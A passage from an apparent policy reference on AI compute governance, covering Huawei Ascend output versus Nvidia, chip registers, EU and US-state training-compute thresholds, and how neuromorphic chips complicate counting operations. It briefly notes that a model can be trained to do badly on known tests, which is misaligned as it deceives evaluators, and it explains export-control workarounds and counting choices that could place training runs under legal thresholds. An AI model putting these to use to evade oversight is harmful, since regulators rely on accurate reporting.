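Counting chips ranks these systems in the right order but exaggerates the difference between them. The full SuperPoD has 114 times as many chips as the Nvidia rack but 23 times the peak rate. The count also depends on what people call a chip. Nvidia first named its next rack NVL144, counting dies, and then renamed it NVL72, counting packages. In a speech before the change, Xu said the SuperPoD had 56.8 times as many processors as that rack. Counting the rack by packages would double that figure.

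### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch bases this number mostly on how much memory it thinks Huawei can get. The table applies the conversion rates above to Epoch's estimates.

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, possibly Chinese |
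| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 339,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | |

Nvidia will produce an estimated 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By these estimates, Huawei will produce about a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much computing power.

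Huawei trails Nvidia by less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with the chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, and finds a gap of nearly 200 times in arithmetic and 71 times in bandwidth. The published bandwidths of all 1.5 million Huawei chips add up to the equivalent of roughly 1.15 million H100s, compared with about 20 million for Nvidia. By that rough calculation, Nvidia leads by a factor of 18 in bandwidth and 26 in arithmetic. Huawei's output therefore looks a little better suited to decoding than to training.

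These estimates are uncertain, especially the breakdown by chip. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Asian distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Two assumptions about how quickly new memory production turns into finished chips cut its estimate for Chinese HBM by a factor of four. The total is better supported, since the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's computing output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. These output figures are peak rates, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

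### Registering the chips

A chip register would record the model, owner and location of each chip. Weaker chips mean more entries for the same computing power, but each missing entry leaves less of that power unrecorded. To keep 4,100 H100-equivalents off the register, someone would have to hide 8,192 Ascend 950s, compared with about 1,640 of the chips in Nvidia's rack. If a register omits 5% of chips at random, it omits about 5% of the computing power, whether the chips are weak or strong.

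The number of suppliers is a bigger difficulty, because every maker has to report its sales. Epoch AI names Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba as other Chinese companies increasing production. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) quotes an executive at Moore Threads, another chip company, who wants the same code to run on all Chinese hardware. That would make it easier for a data centre to buy from several makers, and an official would then need records from all of them.

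Registering only the large systems would be simpler but would miss many chips. A thousand full CloudMatrix systems contain 384,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei had made about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025, so more than a third were probably elsewhere, such as in ordinary servers.

Officials can also count parts before they become chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies for Huawei's chips. An Ascend 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so this was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. They also estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM. Each 910C needs eight stacks, which sets an upper limit of about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI uses the same 13 million figure but assumes that only 80% went to Huawei, which lowers the limit to 1.3 million.

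Counting parts did not reveal the real buyer in time. Huawei got the dies through another company, Sophgo, so TSMC's sales records would have listed Sophgo as the customer. Patel and colleagues also describe how a supplier attached restricted HBM to cheap logic dies, which made the memory legal to ship to China, where buyers could remove and reuse it. A register that recorded only the finished package would have listed a weak chip and omitted the HBM, the valuable part.

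Foreign sales records will become less useful as China makes more of the parts itself. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects in 2026, 990,000 could have Chinese memory, and Huawei increasingly gets its logic dies from SMIC. No foreign exporter would have a sales record for a chip that has both. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. If so, a register of American exports would miss most of the AI chips that Chinese customers are buying. The US also can't require Huawei to build location checks into its chips, as it can with Nvidia.

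These chips are also starting to reach customers abroad. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets. Foreign customers can also rent the chips. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a cluster in southern China that was built for overseas customers and began running in November. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei also planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service to global markets on 30 November. Chips that foreign customers rent in China stay there, so they won't appear in customs records in the customer's country.

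### Finding the halls

Weaker chips are harder to hide because they need more racks and power to supply the same compute. Reaching 20,000 H100-equivalents would take about 110 of Nvidia's racks and 16 megawatts. Matching that with Huawei's CloudMatrix would take 66 systems, with more than 1,000 racks and 37 megawatts. Huawei has announced a cluster of more than 524,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 265,000 H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Huawei doubles down on scale* puts the cluster's floor space at 64,000 square metres.

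Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing. Part of its evidence that a building is operating is that the rooftop cooling fans look blurred, which suggests they are spinning. By August 2026 it estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That would be about 103,000 chips if all were Ascend 910Cs, but some are weaker 910Bs, so the real number is probably higher. It is hard for outsiders to be more exact without a register or an inspection.

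Large orders for optical parts could be another clue, but a less dependable one. Huawei's latest design for the Ascend 960, which it presented in September 2026, links 4,096 chips and matches the peak 8-bit rate of the full Atlas 950. TechNode reports that the design uses 5,500 new optical units in place of 40,000 ordinary modules and saves more than 550 kilowatts. An analyst who assumed the old number of optical parts per chip would underestimate the system's size about sevenfold.

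## Legal thresholds for training compute in the EU and US states

Laws on AI models are largely based on the number of operations in a training run, whatever hardware performs them, so they mostly avoid the problem of comparing Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. The European Union, California and New York have each set a threshold above which a developer has extra duties.

### Three laws and their wording

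| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

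The EU presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold has "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

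California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition. New York's original version had two tests that are not in the final text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists a requirement that the developer had spent more than $100 million on computing, which made the law narrower, and a separate test for distillation (training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's abilities), which made it broader. Spending $5 million on distillation was enough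 to bring the smaller model under the law.

### What counts as an operation

A floating-point number has digits and an exponent that sets the scale, as in scientific notation. An integer is a whole number without an exponent. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", as reproduced in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*. On a literal reading, a training run that used only integers would count as zero in the EU but in full in California.

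This gap makes little difference today, since developers train large models mostly in floating-point formats and use integers mainly for inference. In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model regardless of its compute total. California's wording is broader but the state has no such fallback, so a model that stays below 10²⁶ operations is outside SB 53, however capable it is.

The word "assignment" is also odd. Chips constantly store numbers in memory, and each store is an assignment, but neither of the Commission's methods for estimating total compute includes them.

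The laws also differ on which parts of development count toward the threshold. California and New York count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The European Commission adds the computing used to generate private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing used for all 100 counts. Failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger "parent" model for distillation do not count.

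### Two ways to estimate a total

The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. The hardware-based method is the formula from the start of this reference in different letters:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip and U the utilisation. The model-based method ignores the hardware:

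C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Multiplying the parameter by a value and adding the result to a running sum takes two operations. Working backwards to calculate how the parameter should change takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because the company published the details. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

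C ≈ 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, and a utilisation of 38 to 43%. Taking 40%:

C ≈ 1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵

The second figure is 16% higher, presumably because the chip-hours include time lost to faults and restarts. Both estimates put the model well above the EU threshold and well below the American ones. Utilisation is the least certain input to the hardware method. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. Here that would give 5.5 × 10²⁵, which is too high to fall within the Commission's 30% margin if the model-based figure is right.

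If Meta had used twice as many chips at half the clock speed, N would double, H would halve, and P and D would stay the same, so neither estimate would change.

Poorer communication between the extra chips would not change the true total either. If it made each training step take 20% longer, as in the earlier example, L would rise by 20% and U would fall from 40% to 33%, and the two changes would cancel out. But a developer who kept assuming 40% would report 5.3 × 10²⁵, so utilisation has to be measured again whenever the hardware changes.

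The model-based method can also go wrong, for example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

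Reinforcement learning also needs a different formula, because the model writes many answers and may learn from only a few. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, not six. If a 405-billion-parameter model wrote 10 trillion tokens and then trained on 1 trillion of them, the total would be:

(2 × 10 + 6 × 1) × 10¹² × 405 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁵

That alone would exceed the EU threshold, and more than three quarters of it would come from generating text. Chips are often poorly utilised at that stage, so a hardware estimate would need a separate, lower U for it.

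### What does upset the count

Clock speed may not matter, but several other features of parallel hardware do.

The Commission counts operations equally at any precision, although an H100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours with 16-bit numbers but only 3.5 million with 8-bit ones. An official who estimated an 8-bit run's compute from its H100-hours but assumed 16-bit arithmetic would therefore get half the true total. The export formula avoids this error by including the bit length. But equal counting makes sense for a training threshold if the model learns as much from 8-bit operations as from 16-bit ones.

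If a chip skips half the operations in a run because they multiply by zero, the model-based formula still counts all of them, while a count of the operations the chip performed would be half as large. A run could then be above the American thresholds by one count (1.5 × 10²⁶ operations) and below them by the other (0.75 × 10²⁶). The Commission's annex on estimation does not address this, and the two state laws contain no estimation method. The problem is greater for spiking chips, one subject of *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026), because they work only when signals arrive.

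A chip that is short of memory can discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from six to eight. The Commission lets developers leave this extra third out of their count. A hardware estimate that includes it would make a run on memory-poor chips look larger than the same run on an H100.

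Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a language-model design that avoids matrix multiplication and that researchers had scaled to about 3 billion parameters. The parameters in such a network can be limited to −1, 0 and 1, so the chip only has to add, subtract or skip. A forward pass then needs at most one operation per parameter instead of two, so the factor of 6 in the standard estimate of training compute is too high.

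Engineers count all 128 operations that a V100's tensor core does in one cycle, but there is no settled convention for analogue chips. These chips can store parameters as electrical conductances, apply the inputs as voltages and read the answer from the combined currents. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters does the work of 2 million digital operations in one step, but the multiplication itself uses no floating-point numbers or integers. A regulator could therefore defensibly count that step as 2 million operations, one or none.

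For most of these cases, the best solution is probably to count the operations an ordinary digital chip would need to train the same model in the same way. The model-based method already comes close to this. This count works less well if the new hardware trains a kind of model that an ordinary chip could not run efficiently, since the equivalent total could then far exceed the work anyone would actually do.

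### The 2023 limit on a cluster's rate

The US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and a separate threshold for hardware. Owners had to report any computing cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI (Federal Register, 2023). The government rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

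A limit on the rate of computation depends directly on chip design. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach 10²⁰ operations per second.

| How the official counts | Peak per chip (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 989 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit numbers, half the clock speed | 495 | 202,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit numbers, including skipped zeros | 3,958 | 25,000 |

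The order did not specify a precision, so a cluster of 60,000 H100s could be above or below the limit. Officials settled part of this ambiguity in a 2024 proposal. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* describes a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second "without sparsity", which rules out the last row. The proposal also raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. Officials expected the model and cluster thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies.

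One part of the order used both measurements. It required officials to write rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained a large model. Until officials set other criteria, a run counted if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the hardware limit. At 16 bits, a cluster of 110,000 H100s would have met that limit and could have finished such a run in 27 days at 40% utilisation. At half the clock speed, the same cluster would have taken 53 days to train the same model with the same number of operations, but the run would not have counted because the cluster would have been below the hardware limit.

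Some proposed international treaties still use rates. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, two of which would cap both operations per second and total operations. The stricter of the two, by Miotti, sets the limits at 10¹⁹ operations per second and 10²⁷ in total. At 40% utilisation, a site at the first limit would need almost eight years to reach the second. A rate limit can therefore slow training, which a limit on the total cannot do, but only if inspectors agree on how to rate the speed of unfamiliar chips.

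### Compute as a first filter

Even an accurate compute total may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, objected to the existing thresholds on these grounds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called them shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform older ones trained with far more compute, thanks to better data, better algorithms and more work after the main training run. No one can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

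In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Heim and colleagues accept much of the evidence behind this criticism. They cite estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, and that improvements after training can be worth 5 to 30 times more compute. But they see a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Capability tests would then show how much risk those models pose.

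Supporters of compute thresholds argue mainly that they are practical. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and outsiders could in principle check it afterwards. Capability tests cost more, have no agreed standard, and come after the developer has paid for training. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a known test. Because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly exempts universities and small companies.

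This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing and paperwork. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models that fall below the line, because models missed by the filter don't go on to testing. If algorithms have kept improving at the rate Pistillo and colleagues cite, a developer could now match a 10²⁵-operation model from July 2024 with about 10²⁴ operations. The thresholds can also miss specialised models. The 2023 order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but California and New York have no equivalent.

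Inference creates a further gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold laws attaches a duty to the computing a model uses after its release, although a developer can get better answers by letting a smaller model work for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure that would include both:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

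The weights a and b set how much each kind of compute contributes. If they were equal, ten times more inference would make up for ten times less training. Choosing the weights would be difficult, because the trade-off varies by task and the amount of inference depends partly on the user. But leaving out inference matters for the new hardware, because large numbers of chips with modest arithmetic and fast memory, such as the DF1000, could make existing models more useful or more dangerous without adding to the totals counted under the laws.

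### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Training compute has grown quickly while the legal thresholds have stayed the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months for the compute used to train frontier models. At that pace, it grows from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no model above 10²⁶ when they wrote, but Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

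The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. Harned quotes the relevant article, which gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons. These two reasons can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms make a model of a given size more capable, which is an argument for a lower threshold. More efficient chips make 10²⁵ operations cheaper but don't make the resulting model more capable. More developers then exceed the threshold, so it would have to rise if it is meant to cover only the frontier.

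In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which aims to make the Act simpler to apply. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force.

California's figure is harder to change. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced that power with an annual report. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and the legislature decides whether to make them. New York's regulator will recommend updates in its own annual reports from 2028.

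The Californian department has to consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law applies, which favours a simple total over an index like Hooker's. It also has to consider whether anyone else can verify the answer. Outside verification would be a big change from current practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported and had no independent technical way to check them.

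## Brain-inspired chips and the meaning of an operation

Developers who report their own training compute first have to decide what to count. For GPUs, the settled convention is to count a multiply-add as two operations. For a neuromorphic chip, two engineers reporting in good faith could give totals for the same work that differ by a factor of 40 if one counts every connection in the network and the other counts only the connections that carried a signal.

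### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, every unit outputs a number each time the network runs, and each unit in the next layer multiplies that number by a weight. A spiking neuron outputs either a brief pulse, called a spike, or nothing. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe the usual simplified model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

v(t+1) = λ × v(t) − V × s(t) + x(t+1)

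s(t) = 1 if v(t) ≥ V, otherwise 0

Here v is the neuron's stored charge, x is the input, λ is the share of the charge that remains after each time step, V is the threshold and s is the spike.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the neuron keeps 90% of its charge from one step to the next, and an input of 0.4 arrives at every step. The charge is 0.4 after the first step, 0.76 after the second and 1.08 after the third. The neuron then sends a spike because its charge is over the threshold. At the fourth step, it keeps 90% of the 1.08, adds the input and subtracts the threshold, which leaves 0.38. Some designs reset the charge to zero instead, which discards the excess and so produces fewer spikes.

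A silent neuron requires very little work from the chip, which sends no message for it, reads none of its outgoing weights from memory and does no arithmetic with them. When a neuron does spike, the receiving neurons only have to add the weight, because a spike has the value 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. A GPU gains much less from zeros. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, explain that a GPU's threads run in lockstep and its memory works best with long, regular blocks of data, so skipping scattered zeros often wastes as much time as it saves. If most neurons are active, though, the event-driven chip loses its advantage and still has to send all the messages.

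### Four systems

Intel's Loihi 2 is a research chip for spiking networks. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses (weighted connections). Hala Point, which Intel installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips.

IBM's NorthPole keeps its memory beside its computing units, as neuromorphic chips do, but it does not use spiking neurons. SpiNNaker2 instead runs neuron models as software on many small Arm processor cores. The German company SpiNNcloud sells systems based on it.

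| System | Scale | Timing | Power | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 120 cores per chip | Time steps of varying length | About 1 W per chip in a language-model test | Research |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion neurons | As Loihi 2 | Roughly 1 kW at the same rate | Research |
| NorthPole | 256 cores, 192 MB of on-chip memory | Ordinary clock | 42 W per card in a language-model test | Inference |
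| SpiNNaker2 | Many chips in one system | Processor clocks, with time steps set in software | – | Brain simulation, event-based machine learning |

The power figure for Hala Point, the largest Loihi system, is a rough calculation that leaves out its host computers. Even if the true figure is several times higher, the system draws about as much power as a handful of H100s.

### Why Loihi 2 has no clock speed to compare

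Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, explain that the chip's cores compute and communicate asynchronously, so no shared clock signal drives them. They stay together by means of a barrier: no core begins the next time step until all of them have finished the current one. The length of a step therefore depends on the work. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, a simulator of such chips, model it roughly like this:

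step time = the longer of (slowest core, busiest link) + barrier time

In one simulated vision model, the busiest core needed 20 microseconds per step and the busiest link needed 94, so communication determined the step time. A different input, or a different arrangement of the same network on the same chips, would change the step time.

In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, Loihi 2 chips completed 6,632 steps per second while processing a prompt. The H100's clock rate of 1.85 gigahertz is almost 280,000 times higher, but in a single Loihi 2 step, each core can update thousands of neurons and process all the spikes that reach them. A GPU's peak rate is units × operations per cycle × clock speed, and Loihi 2 has no fixed value for clock speed. To rate such a chip, a regulator would have to measure its performance on a chosen workload or accept the manufacturer's figure for the most synaptic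 events it can process per second.

### Counting one layer

Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. It has a million weights, so a GPU does a million multiply-adds, or 2 million operations. If only 5% of the inputs spike in a given time step, an event-driven chip does far less:

additions per step = activity × inputs × outputs = 0.05 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 50,000

But a spiking network usually needs several time steps to process one input, because a single spike carries little information. The table shows how the total depends on the number of steps and on what the engineer counts. The second row assumes three operations per output neuron in each step, for the leak, the threshold test and the reset.

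| What counts | 1 step | 4 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions that spikes trigger | 50,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The same, plus neuron updates | 53,000 | 212,000 | 1,060,000 |
| Every connection at every step | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| The equivalent GPU layer, run once | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

At 20 steps, the spiking layer does as many additions as the GPU does multiply-adds, and the saving in arithmetic has mostly gone.

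**The choice of rule could decide whether a training threshold applies.** Suppose a run would take 10²⁶ operations on GPUs, and a developer trains an equivalent spiking network with 5% activity and four time steps. If the backward pass were equally sparse, a count of spike-triggered additions would give 10²⁵, far below the Californian threshold. (Under the EU's definition of a floating-point operation, integer additions might not count at all.)

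The number of time steps depends partly on the encoding. In *SpikingBrain*, a neuron's output begins as a whole number, which the chip then encodes as spikes. If each spike is worth 1, the number 256 takes 256 steps. Allowing negative spikes cuts this to 128, and treating the spikes as binary digits cuts it to 8. The encoding also changes the number of spikes. An output of 8 takes eight spikes when each is worth 1, but only one when the spikes are binary digits, since 8 is 1000 in binary. In a layer with 1,000 outputs, the first encoding takes 8,000 additions and the second takes 1,000 to get the same result.

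Researchers already disagree about these counts. Oh and Lee recalculated the energy of a published spiking vision model and found that counting one event per incoming spike, as a chip would, raised the total from 4.2 to 8.5 millijoules per image. They also found that conventions in the training software, such as how neurons reset, could raise a network's estimated energy by up to 80% over an estimate based on how a chip would run it.

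Even a model labeled "spiking" can make little use of spikes. SpikeGPT is a 216-million-parameter language model that its developers describe as a spiking network. When Oh and Lee ran it, spikes triggered only about 3 in every 100,000 synaptic events, and ordinary numbers triggered the rest. An official who assumed 5% activity would therefore have undercounted the model's work about twentyfold.

### An addition is the cheap part

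Most papers on large spiking networks estimate energy use by multiplying the number of operations by 0.9 picojoules, the energy needed for one addition on an old 45-nanometre process. Of the 17 papers that Oh and Lee surveyed, 13 did this or something close to it, and none measured energy on a neuromorphic chip.

This leaves out the energy needed to fetch the weight. On a chip like Loihi 2, Oh and Lee estimate that one synaptic event uses about 23 picojoules, mostly because the core has to read a weight from its memory. The 50,000 additions in the example would then take 1.15 microjoules instead of 0.045. The chip also uses energy to send messages and update neurons, and it draws static power whether or not anything spikes. Including all of this, three published vision models would use 30 to 78 times the energy reported in their papers. One model used less energy than another according to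 the published figures (4.5 against 7.5 millijoules per image), but more according to the new estimates (353 against 317).

These are simulations, and the Loihi 2 energy values rest on a single calibration workload. When Oh and Lee tried the values on an audio task, they underestimated dynamic power by a factor of 11 to 22. The comparison also doesn't show that GPUs would do better, since simple operation counts omit a GPU's memory reads too. But it is good evidence that a spiking chip's operation count can't stand in for its energy use, or vice versa.

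The number of chips is no more dependable. The largest model in the main comparison has 31 million parameters, tiny by current standards, yet it would need 189 Loihi 2 chips. It would need so many because image networks reuse the same weights across the whole picture, and each core needs its own copy of them.

### What these chips have done with language models

Abreu and colleagues ran a 370-million-parameter language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The model uses the design from *Scalable MatMul-free Language Modeling* (2024), which avoids matrix multiplication by limiting the weights in its main layers to −1, 0 and 1. The table compares this run with later work and with a NorthPole test that Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal describe in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

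| Model | Parameters | Hardware | Accuracy | Energy or power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatMul-free model | 370 million | 24 Loihi 2 chips | 39.8% on six tests (similar transformer: 41.1%) | 405 mJ per token, measured |
| Sparser version | 370 million | Loihi 2, projected | 39.7% (before: 41.9%) | 75 mJ per token, projected |
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | GPUs | 65.8% on MMLU (original model: 74.2%) | 85% less than 8-bit arithmetic, idealised estimate |
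| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion | GPUs | 73.6% on MMLU (original model: 75.3%) | – |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 5 billion | GPUs | Over 95% of the original model's scores | 47% less than 8-bit arithmetic, simulated circuit |
| IBM test model | 3 billion | 16 NorthPole cards | – | 24 mJ per token, measured |

The first row is the best direct evidence for Loihi 2. When generating text for one user, the system was almost three times as fast as similar-sized models on an Nvidia Jetson, a small GPU computer for robots and other devices, and used about half the energy per token. But the model was weak. Guessing would score about 33% on those six tests, and a 500-million-parameter conventional model scored 51%. Abreu and colleagues tested the model's accuracy on a GPU and left its first and last layers off the Loihi 2 chips.

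Early estimates of these chips' energy savings have also tended to shrink. Abreu and colleagues predicted 59 millijoules per token from a test on a single chip, then measured seven times as much on 24 chips. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) still cites savings of up to ten times compared with small GPUs, which is closer to what the single-chip prediction implied than to the full measurement.

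That is a reason to be cautious about the second row. Richter and colleagues trained the same model to set small signals to zero, which cut its multiply-adds by about 80% in the layers that run on Loihi 2. They calculated the speed and energy from the earlier measurements instead of running the new model on the chips. They also applied the method to a version with 2.7 billion parameters, whose accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.5%.

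The SpikingBrain models are much larger, but their developers trained them on GPUs. They started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B model, changed its structure, and continued training on hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX. During training, the software combines all the time steps into one calculation that suits a GPU. It divides each value by the threshold and rounds to a whole number of spikes, which a neuromorphic chip could later produce one time step at a time. Switching to spikes reduced accuracy by about 2%.

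Ordinary compute accounting therefore works for SpikingBrain. The 76-billion-parameter model uses about 12 billion parameters per token and trained on 160 billion tokens, so the standard formula gives:

C ≈ 6 × 12 × 10⁹ × 160 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

That is roughly a thousandth of the EU threshold. Adding the original training of Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens brings the total to about 8 × 10²³, still well below the threshold.

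Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) needed even less training for the successor, *SpikingBrain2.0*, converting a text model and an image-and-text model in under 7,000 hours of A100 time. They note that neuromorphic hardware is "not yet widely available", so they simulated a circuit to estimate the savings. The simulated circuit used 47% less power than a conventional 8-bit design, which is a useful saving but much smaller than the first paper's idealised estimate of 85%.

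Nobody has publicly reported training a frontier-scale model on neuromorphic hardware. The largest brain-inspired language models were trained on GPU clusters, and the experiments on Loihi 2 and NorthPole only ran existing models. The published work on SpiNNaker2 is also small in scale. *Modeling and Optimizing Performance Bottlenecks for Neuromorphic Accelerators* (2025) cites a 2024 paper about language modelling on a single SpiNNaker2 chip.

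### Do present rules miss these systems?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal argue that AI rules assume a developer trains a model once, in one place, on a known dataset, and then leaves it unchanged. Officials can then add up the operations, inspect the weights and ask where the data came from. A neuromorphic system could violate these assumptions because it computes only when events occur and may keep changing its own weights as it learns from its surroundings.

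NeuroBench is a set of shared tests and measurements that Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues (2023) developed with universities and companies including Intel. Before it, one laboratory might report spikes per neuron and another joules per answer, often on tasks that favoured its own chip. NeuroBench measures accuracy, delay, power and energy per sample on common tasks. Kashif and colleagues want to build on it with regulation that would require makers of AI chips for small devices to publish the energy needed for one answer on a standard test.

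Their main evidence against compute thresholds is NorthPole, which produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. This doesn't support the argument very well. NorthPole uses less energy per operation, but it does normal arithmetic, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token on either chip. The comparison is also uneven, since NorthPole processed 28 requests at a time and the H100 only one. If the H100's throughput had risen in proportion with 28 requests, NorthPole's advantage would have been about 2.6 times.

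Energy per answer also has problems as a regulatory measure. Oh and Lee mention two published reports of the same Loihi measurement that differ by a factor of seven, because only one includes the chip's built-in conventional processors. A regulator could fix that by defining what to include. A harder problem is that energy measures efficiency, not danger, so the same model would look less worrying on a more efficient chip.

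The small scale of current hardware also makes the issue less urgent, at least for frontier models. Abreu and colleagues expected to need 31 chips for their complete 370-million-parameter model, or about 12 million parameters per chip. At that rate, just storing the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 56,000 Loihi 2 chips, or 49 Hala Points, and training it would take more. Reuther and colleagues include NorthPole in their list of commercial AI processors but not Loihi 2 or SpiNNaker2. Kashif and colleagues call the supply chain "still juvenile", with small production runs and high engineering costs, so anyone who wanted to escape a training threshold this way would first have to develop the industry that makes these chips.

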